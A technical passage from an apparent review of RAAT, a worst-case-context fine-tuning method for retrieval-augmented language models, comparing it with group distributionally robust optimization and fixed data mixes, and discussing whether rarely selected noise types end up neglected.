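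They also worked out why the worst copy has a different effect from the average. If the alterations are small random noise of size $\sigma$, the expected loss on the worst of $m$ copies is

$$L(x,\theta) + c\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x,\theta)\rVert_2 + O(\sigma^2)$$

where $c$ grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$. The middle term is large when the loss changes steeply with the input, so minimizing the whole expression favors models that are less sensitive to small changes. Average training has no such term, because to first order the increases and decreases in loss cancel out. The result doesn't carry over directly to RAAT, since a retrieved passage is not a small random change to a prompt. Nor are RAAT's contexts interchangeable. The copies in *MaxUp* all come from the same random procedure, so none is harder on average, but a counterfactual passage may have the largest loss for question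 after question.

*Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* (2021) weights the altered copies to give the largest weighted average loss, with a separate term that keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. Without that term, all the weight would go to the copy with the largest loss, as in RAAT.

Other researchers have selected high-loss examples to speed up training. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (2019) describes a method that runs the forward pass on every example but skips the backward pass for most low-loss examples. It reached its target error rates up to 3.5 times faster than standard training. Unlike RAAT, which selects among versions of the same example, this method selects among different examples.

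Balles and colleagues later compared selecting high-loss examples with selecting examples at random, a comparison the 2019 work lacked. Across five combinations of model and dataset, high-loss selection did not consistently beat random selection. When they mislabelled 10% of the training examples, high-loss selection did much worse than with clean labels, because mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss.

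RAAT is less prone to this last problem because a wrong reference answer raises the loss under all four contexts, and the question still gets only one training step per pass through the data. The random comparison is still relevant because it separates the benefit of choosing the context with the largest loss from the benefit of training on varied examples.

### What RAAT selected

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the 4,500 training questions of RAG-Bench for two epochs, or complete passes through the data. They counted which context each of the 9,000 updates used.

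| Selected context | Updates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With counterfactual noise | 3,165 | 35.2% |
| With relevant noise | 2,706 | 30.1% |
| Golden alone | 1,758 | 19.5% |
| With irrelevant noise | 1,371 | 15.2% |

If training had used the contexts equally, each would have received 2,250 updates. Relevant and counterfactual noise together accounted for 65% of updates, which fits the finding that these two types lowered untuned models' scores the most. About one update in five used no noise.

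The golden passage alone had the largest loss more often than the context with irrelevant noise, which is surprising because adding an irrelevant passage lowered the untuned model's F1 by 9.4 points. Fine-tuning probably removes most of that harm. A model that Fang and colleagues trained on all four contexts had a slightly higher EM with an irrelevant passage (81.20) than without one (80.17). If the two losses are nearly equal, small differences between questions will determine which is larger.

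Fang and colleagues interpret the counts as a preference for examples that can significantly improve robustness. But a high loss only means the model does badly on a context, and training on that context may not help much. The counts are also totals for the whole run, so they don't show whether the selection moved away from counterfactual passages as the model improved, the way it does in the example with four losses.

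### How RAAT compared with other training

The main comparison is between RAAT and four other ways of fine-tuning the same model:

- RALM-golden trains on the golden passage alone.
- RetRobust is the equal mixture of passages that Yoran and colleagues used.
- RALM-retrieved trains on the top two search results.
- RALM-multiple trains on all four contexts of every question, so it is the average training to which worst-case selection is an alternative.

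The table gives F1 under each test context, followed by the averages of F1 and EM.

| Training | Golden alone | Irrelevant | Relevant | Counterfactual | Average F1 | Average EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RALM-golden | 80.31 | 79.33 | 73.26 | 73.08 | 76.50 | 69.62 |
| RetRobust | 80.10 | 79.25 | 74.81 | 75.46 | 77.41 | 70.88 |
| RALM-retrieved | 80.04 | 81.09 | 75.99 | 73.10 | 77.55 | 70.74 |
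| RALM-multiple | 85.47 | 85.27 | 83.07 | 83.25 | 84.27 | 79.73 |
| RAAT | 87.15 | 86.80 | 85.14 | 86.29 | 86.35 | 82.23 |

RAAT has the highest score in every column. It leads RALM-multiple by an average of 2.08 points in F1 and 2.50 in EM. The F1 lead is largest with counterfactual noise (3.04 points) and smallest with irrelevant noise (1.53), which are the types RAAT selected most and least often, respectively. The EM leads follow this pattern less closely, and the largest is with the golden passage alone.

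The lead over RetRobust is much bigger, at 8.94 points of F1 and 11.35 of EM, but RALM-multiple, which does no selection, achieves more than three quarters of it. One reason is that RetRobust never trains on counterfactual passages made like those in the test. This can't be the only reason, because RALM-multiple also does better when the test context has no noise. It scores 85.47 with the golden passage alone, about 5 points more than RALM-golden, which trained on that kind of context. RALM-multiple has four training examples for each question where RALM-golden has one, so part of its advantage may come from more training.

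The amount of training could also affect the comparison with RAAT. Fang and colleagues report 9,000 updates for RAAT but give no figure for RALM-multiple, which has 18,000 training examples (four contexts for each of 4,500 questions). Two epochs would take 36,000 updates with one example each, or 9,000 if the four contexts for a question shared an update. If RALM-multiple took 36,000 updates, RAAT outperformed it with a quarter as many, which would be a strong result for selection. But if RALM-multiple stopped after 9,000 updates of one example each, it was trained on only half of its data, and the comparison would favor RAAT. The number of updates is worth checking in the published training scripts before relying on the two-point lead.

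No run uses worst-case selection alone, with both the classification loss and the spread penalty removed. Removing only the classification loss lowered the averages to 85.86 F1 and 81.71 EM, and removing only the spread penalty lowered them to 85.63 and 81.57. If these effects were additive, selection alone would score about 85.1 F1 and 81.1 EM, only 0.9 and 1.3 points above RALM-multiple. But they may not be additive, because the loss and the penalty both give the unselected contexts some influence on training, so one may partly compensate for the absence of the other.

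Differences this small could also be due to chance. With 3,000 test questions, an EM of about 80 has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points from the choice of questions alone. The full lead of 2.50 points is probably too large to be explained by that choice. But Fang and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training questions, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

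The most useful missing experiment is probably the random choice that Balles and colleagues used. A program could pick one of the four contexts at random for each question and train for the same 9,000 updates, without forward passes on the other three. If this model scored close to RAAT, the benefit would come from the variety of the contexts, and there would be little reason to look for the one with the largest loss. RetRobust chooses at random, but from a different set of passages, so we can't tell from its lower score whether choosing the largest loss helps.

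## How the rule relates to group distributionally robust optimization

RAAT uses the four contexts in proportions that depend on the model's losses, whereas choosing among them at random would fix the proportions. An older method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), also uses losses to weight training data, but it raises the weight of a whole group of examples when the group's average loss is high. If the groups are noise types, group DRO averages the loss over questions and then takes the maximum across types, while RAAT takes the maximum for each question and then averages, so the two methods can favor quite different models.

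### Distributionally robust optimization

Average training prepares a model for test questions that resemble the training data, including in how often each kind of context comes up. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares it for a range of possible tests. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

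Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $Q$ is a probability distribution giving how often each example would come up in a test. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains all the distributions on which the model should do well, and $\sup$ takes the largest expected loss over that set.

The uncertainty set could contain every distribution within some distance of the training data. But if the distance is large, this includes implausible tests, such as one made up mostly of mislabelled questions, and a model trained for them may be too pessimistic. Group DRO allows only mixtures of $m$ groups that the researcher defines in advance:

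$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1\Big\}$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $q_g$ is the group's share of the mixture. For RAAT's data, the natural groups are the four contexts. One mixture would be 70% golden alone and 10% of each of the others. Another would be counterfactual noise for every question.

The protection doesn't extend to contexts outside the groups. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports that models trained with distracting passages were more robust when the test contained the same type of noise, but not necessarily after other changes to the retrieved list, such as leaving out the second ranking stage.

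### The worst mixture is a single group

The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses. Suppose these losses, each averaged over all questions, are 0.4 for the golden passage alone, 0.5 with irrelevant noise, 1.1 with relevant noise and 1.3 with counterfactual noise. With equal shares, the mixture's loss is 0.825. Moving a tenth of the mixture from relevant to counterfactual noise raises it by 0.1 × (1.3 − 1.1) = 0.02. Moving any other group's share to counterfactual noise also raises the loss, so the worst mixture is counterfactual noise alone, with a loss of 1.3.

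In general, if $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$,

$$\sum_{g} q_g L_g \;\le\; \sum_{g} q_g \max_h L_h \;=\; \max_h L_h$$

because the shares add up to 1. The two sides are equal when the group with the largest loss has the whole share. Group DRO can therefore ignore the infinitely many mixtures and minimize the largest of $m$ averages. If several groups tie for the largest loss, any mixture of them is equally bad. Ties are common at the end of training, since lowering the worst loss often raises another until the two meet.

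### Updating the group weights

An algorithm could find the worst group at each step and train only on that. But the exact group averages would require a pass through all the data, and estimates from a few examples are noisy, so the choice could jump around. Sagawa and colleagues saw instability in some settings with an earlier algorithm of this kind. Their own gives each group a weight and changes it gradually:

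```
start with equal weights q[1], ..., q[m]
repeat:
    pick a group g at random
    draw an example from group g and compute its loss
    q[g] = q[g] * exp(step_size * loss)
    divide all the weights by their sum
    take one gradient step on q[g] * loss
```

A group with a higher loss gets a larger multiplier when it is sampled, so its share of the weight grows and the others' shares shrink. The table shows the weights for the four losses above, assuming the losses stay constant and the program updates all four weights at every step with a step size of 0.1.

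| Steps | Golden alone | Irrelevant | Relevant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

In a real run, training on counterfactual noise would lower the loss on that noise. If relevant noise then had the higher loss, the weights would begin to shift back toward it, but slowly, because each weight depends on all the losses so far. RAAT's selection depends only on the current losses for one question.

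The weights added less than 5% to the running time in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. They also proved that for convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the worst-group loss approaches its best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the remaining error takes about four times as many steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

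Researchers still use this update. *TPO* (2026), a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse responses, applies it and then keeps the weights within a set distance of a reference mixture. *STaR-DRO* (2026) criticizes it for spreading weight over all groups when only a few are hard.

### The largest average and the average of the largest

Let $L_{ik}$ be the generation loss on question $i$ with context $k$, for $n$ questions. Leaving out the two terms that RAAT adds to its loss, the objectives are

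$$G(\theta) = \max_{k} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{ik} \qquad\text{(group DRO)}$$

$$W(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{k} L_{ik} \qquad\text{(RAAT)}$$

*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses the largest group average for models that do badly on some groups, and the average of the largest losses for a separate problem, attacks on images.

RAAT's objective is never smaller than group DRO's. For any question $i$ and any context $k$, the loss $L_{ik}$ is at most the largest loss for that question. Averaging over the questions gives

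$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{ik} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} L_{ij} = W(\theta)$$

This holds for every $k$, including the context with the largest average, so $G(\theta) \le W(\theta)$.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are just two questions and two noise types, with these losses:

| Question | Relevant noise | Counterfactual noise | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
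| Willie Nelson | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Pink Floyd | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Group DRO's objective is 1.1, the same as the ordinary average over all four losses. Both noise types have the same average loss, so there is no reason to favor either. RAAT's objective is 2.0, because each question has a context on which the model does badly. RAAT would train the Nelson question with relevant noise and the Pink Floyd question with counterfactual noise.

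Both objectives equal 1.2 for a second model with a loss of 1.2 in all four cases. This model is therefore slightly worse than the uneven model under group DRO and much better under RAAT. It's not obvious which model would answer more questions correctly. The uneven model probably gets about half of its answers right, because a loss of 0.2 corresponds to a mean token probability of 0.82, and a loss of 2.0 to 0.14. At 1.2 the mean probability is 0.30, so the even model could get every answer right or every answer wrong, depending on whether some wrong token is more probable.

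The two objectives are equal when a single context has the largest loss for every question, with ties allowed. If counterfactual noise cost 2.0 on both questions and relevant noise 0.2, both objectives would be 2.0. No other case gives equality. Let $k^*$ be the context with the largest average. Then

$$W(\theta) - G(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_j L_{ij} - L_{ik^*}\Big)$$

None of the terms in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero.

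RAAT's training run was probably far from this case. The context with counterfactual noise had the largest loss in only 35.2% of updates, and the golden passage alone had it in 19.5%. It seems unlikely that these totals arose because the context with the largest loss was the same for every question at any given time but changed during training. The golden passage alone would then have had the largest loss for every question during about a fifth of the run.

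The number of questions per update also affects what the method minimizes, unless the program selects a context separately for each question. Suppose it instead averages the loss for each type of context over a batch and trains on the type with the largest average. This matches RAAT's selection when the batch has one question and selects the worst group, as group DRO's objective requires, when the batch has all of them. Batches of intermediate size fall between the two. The number of updates that Fang and colleagues report implies one question per update.

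### What the adversary knows

In both objectives, an imagined adversary chooses contexts to raise the model's loss. Group DRO's adversary chooses one mixture of noise types for all questions, and each question's type is drawn from it at random. RAAT's adversary instead chooses a type for each question after seeing it.

RAAT is also a form of DRO, with a larger uncertainty set than group DRO's. Słowik and Bottou (2022) describe adversarial training this way in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*. Their uncertainty set has one distribution for each function that maps every example to an allowed alteration of it. For retrieval, such a function assigns a context to each question. With 4,500 questions and four contexts per question, there are $4^{4500}$ assignments. Only four of them give every question the same kind of context, and group DRO's uncertainty set consists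 of those four and their mixtures. A maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, which is another proof of the inequality. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that other researchers have also treated resistance to adversarial attacks as a special case of distributional robustness.

A faulty retriever is more like group DRO's adversary. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) simulates a faulty retriever by giving each retrieved passage the same chance of being replaced with a random one, whatever the question. The experimenters set that probability, while group DRO prepares a model for any probability.

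Real retrievers' errors depend on the question. A question about an obscure song may bring up pages on the wrong band, while one about a famous song may bring up pages on the right band that omit the album. The resulting average loss could be higher than group DRO's objective, because the bad passages may happen to be the ones the model handles worst. It can't be higher than RAAT's objective if the retriever returns only contexts that RAAT also considers. To reach RAAT's objective, a retriever would have to find the highest-loss context every time, which requires access to the correct answer and the model's parameters, since the generation loss depends on both.

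A person who plants false passages is more like RAAT's adversary, because they can choose a question and write a passage for it. In the default test of *PRA-RAG* (2026), a defense against such attacks, one of the eight retrieved passages is planted (20%, rounded down). But this person gains little from choosing among noise types, because a planted passage that gives a wrong answer is always counterfactual noise. Most of the skill is in the wording, which RAAT's adversary can't change. It can only choose among the four contexts for each question.

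A method could combine the two adversaries. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) gives an algorithm that first alters each example to raise its loss, with a penalty for large changes, and then updates the group weights exponentially. For retrieval, the first step might rewrite each counterfactual passage to mislead the current model, which would make it closer to a planted passage than anything in RAG-Bench. The second step would set how much training each noise type gets.

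### Matching group DRO with a fixed mix

If group DRO settles on certain weights, a researcher could use those weights from the start and minimize an ordinary weighted average. For convex losses, the right weights give the same solution. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and these average losses:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \theta^2, \qquad L_{\text{cf}} = (\theta-2)^2 + 2$$

| Training | $\theta$ | Relevant | Counterfactual | Mean of the two |
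|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Group DRO | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Fixed weights of ¼ and ¾ | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Group DRO lowers the worst loss from 3.00 to 2.25 but raises the mean from 2.00 to 2.25. At its solution, the relevant loss has a slope of 3 and the counterfactual loss has a slope of −1. These slopes cancel when the relevant loss has a weight of ¼ and the counterfactual loss has a weight of ¾, so the same solution minimizes that weighted average. Training on three counterfactual contexts for every relevant one would therefore reach the same model without an adversary.

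In the general case, group DRO's solution minimizes the largest loss, so no small change in the parameters can lower all the losses tied for largest at once. Słowik and Bottou show that some weighted average of these losses' gradients must then be zero. For a convex loss, a point with zero gradient is a minimum, so group DRO's solution also minimizes the average loss under those weights.

The weights depend on the solution, so in general they are as hard to find as the solution itself. With four contexts, however, a search is feasible, because there are only 35 mixes if the shares are multiples of 25% and 286 if they are multiples of 10%. Someone could also run group DRO once and average its weights over the run. A search has the advantage that it can pick the mix with the best EM on validation questions, whereas group DRO's weights depend only on the loss.

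For neural networks, the equivalence can fail. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two losses whose maximum is smallest at a point where their average has a local peak, so training on the average would move away from group DRO's solution. In an example by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO reaches a worst-group loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are rare in large networks because the loss tends to be nearly flat in most directions along the path of training, though they would like more evidence. In an earlier version of their paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), they conclude that an efficient DRO algorithm and a well-chosen mix do not differ substantially in practice.

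Whether the groups' losses are comparable also matters. A group that is hard for reasons training can't fix, as may happen when two passages contradict each other, can determine the maximum loss. Słowik and Bottou warn that small improvements on such a group may then greatly increase the losses of the others. They suggest subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss that the same model could reach if trained on that group alone. In the example above, these lowest losses are 0 for relevant noise and 2 for counterfactual noise, and group DRO on the adjusted losses gives $\theta = 1$, the same as equal weights. Słowik and Bottou also prove that any minimum of the loss on a fixed mix solves a DRO problem with suitable amounts subtracted from the group losses. Choosing a mix is therefore much like choosing how much worse the model may do on one noise type than on another.

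A tuned mix of noise types could therefore plausibly match group DRO, but it couldn't generally match RAAT, even with convex losses, because the weights that reproduce RAAT's solution can differ from question to question. In the two-question example, all the weight would have to go on relevant noise for the Nelson question and on counterfactual noise for the Pink Floyd question. The RAG-Bench training set would require 18,000 weights, far too many to tune by hand.

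This suggests an experiment that Fang and colleagues didn't include in their main comparison. It would assign context types to questions at random, in the same overall proportions that RAAT ended up using. If the resulting model did as well as RAAT, the overall mix would explain RAAT's results, and selecting a context for each question would be unnecessary.

### Group DRO on small groups

Sagawa and colleagues developed their method for a different problem, in which a model learns a shortcut that works for most examples. In the MultiNLI dataset, for example, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nobody" often appear in contradictions, so a model may answer "contradiction" whenever one is present. The researchers divided the sentence pairs into six groups by correct label and whether a negation word was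 present. The smallest group, in which there was a negation word but one sentence did follow from the other, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

They also used two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 images showed blond men.

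At first, group DRO hardly helped on MultiNLI. Under standard training, minimizing the average loss gave 65.7% accuracy on the worst group, and group DRO gave 66.4%. Both models got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group, so there was almost no loss left to reweight. The failures came from poor generalization to new examples in the small groups.

Group DRO worked once the researchers kept the models from fitting the training data so closely. One way was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

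| Dataset | Worst group, average training | Worst group, group DRO | All examples, average training | All examples, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |

Accuracy over all examples fell by roughly 1 to 3 points. The gains on the image datasets look larger than they are because early stopping made the models trained on average loss much worse on their worst groups. Without early stopping, those models' worst-group accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA and 60.0% on Waterbirds.

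Sagawa and colleagues also tested a fixed reweighting that sampled every group equally often. After a wider search over training settings, its worst-group accuracy reached 83.3% on CelebA (against 88.9% for group DRO and 47.8% for average training) and 88.0% on Waterbirds (against 91.4% and 63.7%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below both average training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Equal weights are only one possible mix, so a tuned mix might still have matched group DRO. Słowik and Bottou cite unpublished work by David Lopez-Paz in which simple rebalancing improved the worst group as much as regularized group DRO.

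The lesson about overfitting probably also applies to retrieval. If a model memorized the answers to all 4,500 training questions, its loss would be close to zero in every context, leaving little for group DRO or RAAT to reduce. RAAT's two passes at a low learning rate may amount to early stopping.

The gains from group DRO are a poor guide to retrieval, because RAG-Bench has no small groups. Every question appears with all four contexts, so each group has 4,500 examples, and average training already gives the groups equal weight. On MultiNLI, sampling the groups equally means drawing each example in the smallest group about 23 times per pass, which makes memorization more likely. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. In RAG-Bench this term would have no effect,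 because it would be the same for all four groups. Group DRO could still help with differences in difficulty between noise types.

RAAT can select the largest loss without noise-type labels, although its classification loss needs them. Group DRO needs a type label for each noise passage, and automatic labels are sometimes wrong. One experiment suggests that group DRO can tolerate such errors. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the correct groups were used and 37.8% when the model was trained on the average loss.

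### Group DRO for language models

Group DRO has since been used to train language models in other areas. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to mathematics problems, with models rewarded for correct solutions. The method groups problems by how often the model currently solves them, moves problems between groups as the model improves, and gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. Compared with uniform sampling, it increased the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 9.74%, 13.13% and 8.96% in relative terms for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The grouping changes with the model's abilities, whereas noise types stay the same throughout training.

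No published study seems to apply group DRO to types of retrieval noise. *Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization* (2025) also uses the abbreviation "DRO", but for a different method, which trains a passage selector together with the model that writes the answer.

The experiment would require fairly little computation. RAG-Bench already contains the four groups, and the algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues needs only one context per step. If a forward pass is one unit, a step takes 3 units, compared with 6 or 7 when selecting one of four contexts. Group DRO might need more steps, since each one uses a single context without checking whether it has the highest loss. Giving both methods the same total computation would show whether choosing a context for each question is worth the extra forward passes.

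## Whether the unselected noise types are neglected

Worst-case selection could make the model worse at handling the noise types it rarely trains on, even if its average score improves. RAAT's published results contain one sign of this, for irrelevant noise, but it comes from a single training run and is hard to explain.

### Two meanings of neglect

A noise type could be considered neglected if its training loss ends up higher than that of the type the model is training on. Worst-case selection largely prevents this by switching to whichever context has the largest loss, but the switch can come too late. In the run by Fang and colleagues, each question came up only twice, so if another noise type's loss became the largest after the second time, nothing corrected it.

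Neglect could also mean that a noise type does worse than it would have done under average training. Nothing in the objective prevents this. Suppose the two methods end with the following (invented) average losses:

| Context | Average training | Worst-case selection |
|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| With irrelevant noise | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| With relevant noise | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| With counterfactual noise | 1.2 | 0.9 |
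| Mean | 0.60 | 0.75 |

If the losses are the same for every question, worst-case selection has achieved its aim of lowering the largest loss, which fell from 1.2 to 0.9. Counterfactual noise still has the largest loss, so training does not switch to another noise type. But the loss with irrelevant noise has risen from 0.3 to 0.8, which lowers the mean token probability from 0.74 to 0.45.

If both methods fully minimized their objectives, some neglect of this kind would be unavoidable whenever selection helped any type. Let $A_k$ be the average training loss under context $k$ after average training, and $B_k$ the same loss after worst-case selection. Average training finds the lowest possible sum of the four losses, so

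$$\sum_k B_k \;\ge\; \sum_k A_k$$

If $B_k$ is below $A_k$ for counterfactual noise, it must be above $A_k$ for at least one other context. Yet RAAT scored higher than average training in all four contexts. This is consistent with the inequality, which applies only to training losses at the exact minimum. Two passes at a low learning rate probably end far from that minimum, and test scores also depend on how well the model generalizes.

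From here on, neglect means doing worse than under average training.

### The argument for neglect

The case for expecting neglect has three premises:

- A context that the rule doesn't select adds nothing to the generation gradient at that step.
- Training on one noise type teaches the model too little about the others.
- The rule doesn't switch often enough to make up for this.

If all three hold, the types with the fewest updates should do worse than under average training.

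The claim about the gradient is true by definition for selection alone. RAAT's two added terms draw on the other contexts, but neither directly trains the model to answer correctly from those contexts. One of the terms, the spread penalty, even pushes the smallest loss up.

The claim about switching is weaker. RAAT trained on irrelevant noise 61% as often as it would have if it had used the contexts equally, and on the golden passage by itself 78% as often. The model still trained on both contexts, and the missing updates matter only if it had more to learn from them.

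However, the rule can't respond to a rising loss until that loss becomes the largest. If the model can't resolve some contradictions, the loss on counterfactual noise could stay at 0.9 however long training lasts. The loss on irrelevant noise could then rise from 0.3 to almost 0.9 without the rule ever selecting it.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether training on one noise type transfers to the others. The best objection to the argument is that all four contexts require the same skill. Each contains the same golden passage and has the same correct answer, so every update trains the model to find that answer in that passage, whatever else is in the prompt.

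### Transfer to irrelevant noise

An older experiment supports this objection. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) tested FiD, a model that reads many retrieved passages at once, on Natural Questions. FiD scored 53.2 when random passages replaced half of its search results, about the same as with the original results. When 99% of the passages were random and the remaining one was golden, it scored 55.5. With only random passages, it scored 3.6. Training on ordinary search results was enough for FiD to pick out one useful passage among many irrelevant ones.

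The model that Fang and colleagues trained on golden passages alone behaved similarly. An irrelevant passage hurt its performance little, while the other two types of noise hurt it much more. The shared skill seems nearly enough for irrelevant noise but clearly not enough for the other two types. This suits worst-case selection, which makes most of its updates on those two.

Transfer is worse when the golden passage is missing. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B in three ways and tested each model with a random passage in place of a useful one. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs. Scores are exact match (EM) for Natural Questions and F1 for 2WikiMQA, whose questions need several steps.

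| Training | Natural Questions | 2WikiMQA |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 31.1 ± 0.1 | 40.4 ± 0.8 |
| Top search result only | 31.4 ± 0.5 | 37.5 ± 1.0 |
| Top, low-ranked and random passages | 33.8 ± 0.2 | 41.6 ± 0.2 |

Training on top results gave no clear benefit with random passages on Natural Questions, and on 2WikiMQA it was worse than training without passages. The models had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, and practice at finding answers in passages doesn't teach that. RAAT's contexts always include the golden passage, so the FiD result is the closer comparison.

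### Transfer between easy and hard passages

A model trained only on irrelevant noise can fail badly on relevant noise. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) trained the language model T5-XL to answer when a passage contained the answer and to reply "unanswerable" when the passage was random. The model correctly abstained on 98.0% of new random passages, but on only 1.1% of passages that ChatGPT had written to discuss the question without answering it. It had probably learned to check whether the passage and the question were on the same topic.

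The researchers fixed this by adding training questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which people wrote unanswerable questions to fit a given passage. Abstention rose to 99.9% on the ChatGPT passages, and from 68.1% to 100.0% on a third kind of passage, which mentioned the right answer in an unrelated setting. Abstention on random passages stayed at 98.3%, but the training data still included random passages, so this doesn't show that hard examples alone would have been enough.

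Worst-case selection favors hard contexts, so the important question for RAAT is whether training on hard contexts carries over to easy ones. The closest thing to a test of this is an appendix by Amiraz and colleagues, which breaks down their fine-tuning results by the kind of passage in the test. They trained on either ordinary search results, results from a retriever with a second ranking stage, or the set rich in hard distracting passages. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions when the context included a relevant passage.

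| Training passages | Ordinary results | Re-ranked results | Hard passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 60.1 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary results | 66.9 | 66.8 | 54.7 |
| Re-ranked results | 66.0 | 68.9 | 55.7 |
| Hard passages | 61.1 | 61.2 | 57.6 |

The model trained on hard passages did best on hard passages, but on ordinary results it was 5.8 points behind the model trained on them. On re-ranked results it was behind even the untuned model. It also trailed on ordinary results for the three datasets not used in training, by 3.4 points on PopQA, 1.7 on TriviaQA and 2.5 on WebQuestions. This looks very much like neglect of the easier contexts.

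The loss of accuracy on ordinary results may have another explanation. Half of the hard training examples had no golden passage, while the overall accuracies imply that about 79% of the ordinary test contexts on Natural Questions had a relevant passage. If the ordinary training set was similar, the model trained on it had much more practice at using one. That difference doesn't arise in RAAT. The loss wasn't universal, either. Training the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on hard passages improved its accuracy on ordinary results by 1.4 points on TriviaQA and 2.6 on WebQuestions, compared with training on ordinary results.

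Ding and colleagues tested the opposite extreme by training only on passages from other questions' search results. On ordinary search results, Llama-3-8B then had an average EM of 45.87, almost the same as after training on golden passages (46.01), but lower than after training on the top search result (49.15). Llama-2-7b-chat showed the same pattern, with scores of 39.82, 39.34 and 41.66 in the same order. Since irrelevant passages can't teach a model to find an answer in a text, the similar scores suggest that much of what fine-tuning teaches, such as the expected form of an answer, doesn't depend on the passages.

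### Transfer to and from counterfactual noise

Models seem to need more dedicated training on counterfactual noise. Fang and colleagues trained two of their comparison models without counterfactual passages. The table gives the change in F1 relative to the model trained on golden passages alone.

| Training | Irrelevant | Relevant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two search results | +1.76 | +2.73 | +0.02 |
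| RetRobust mixture | −0.08 | +1.55 | +2.38 |

Training on search results helped with the other two types of noise but not with counterfactual noise. The RetRobust mixture did help with counterfactual noise, perhaps because its contexts often lack a golden passage and so train the model to rely somewhat less on them. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

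Tu and colleagues built training data with each type of noise separately and with a mixture, but they don't report how a model trained on one type did on the others. In a related experiment, they trained one version of Llama-3.2-3B to answer from ordinary search results and, as a separate task, to label each passage as helpful or as one of the three noise types. Unlike their full method, this version included no training on answering from contexts to which the researchers had added noise.

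| Test contexts | Untuned | Ordinary answering and labelling | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% relevant noise | 38.2 | 45.2 | 44.5 |
| 40% irrelevant noise | 38.3 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| 40% counterfactual noise | 32.8 | 41.3 | 44.2 |
| 100% counterfactual noise | 9.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |

Training the model to answer from planted noise made almost no difference to EM with moderate amounts of relevant or irrelevant noise. It raised EM by 2.9 points with counterfactual noise and by 11.1 when every passage was counterfactual. No version was trained on ordinary answering alone, so it's unclear how much the labelling task contributed. If it helped a lot, RAAT's classification loss might also help the model handle the noise types that selection skips.

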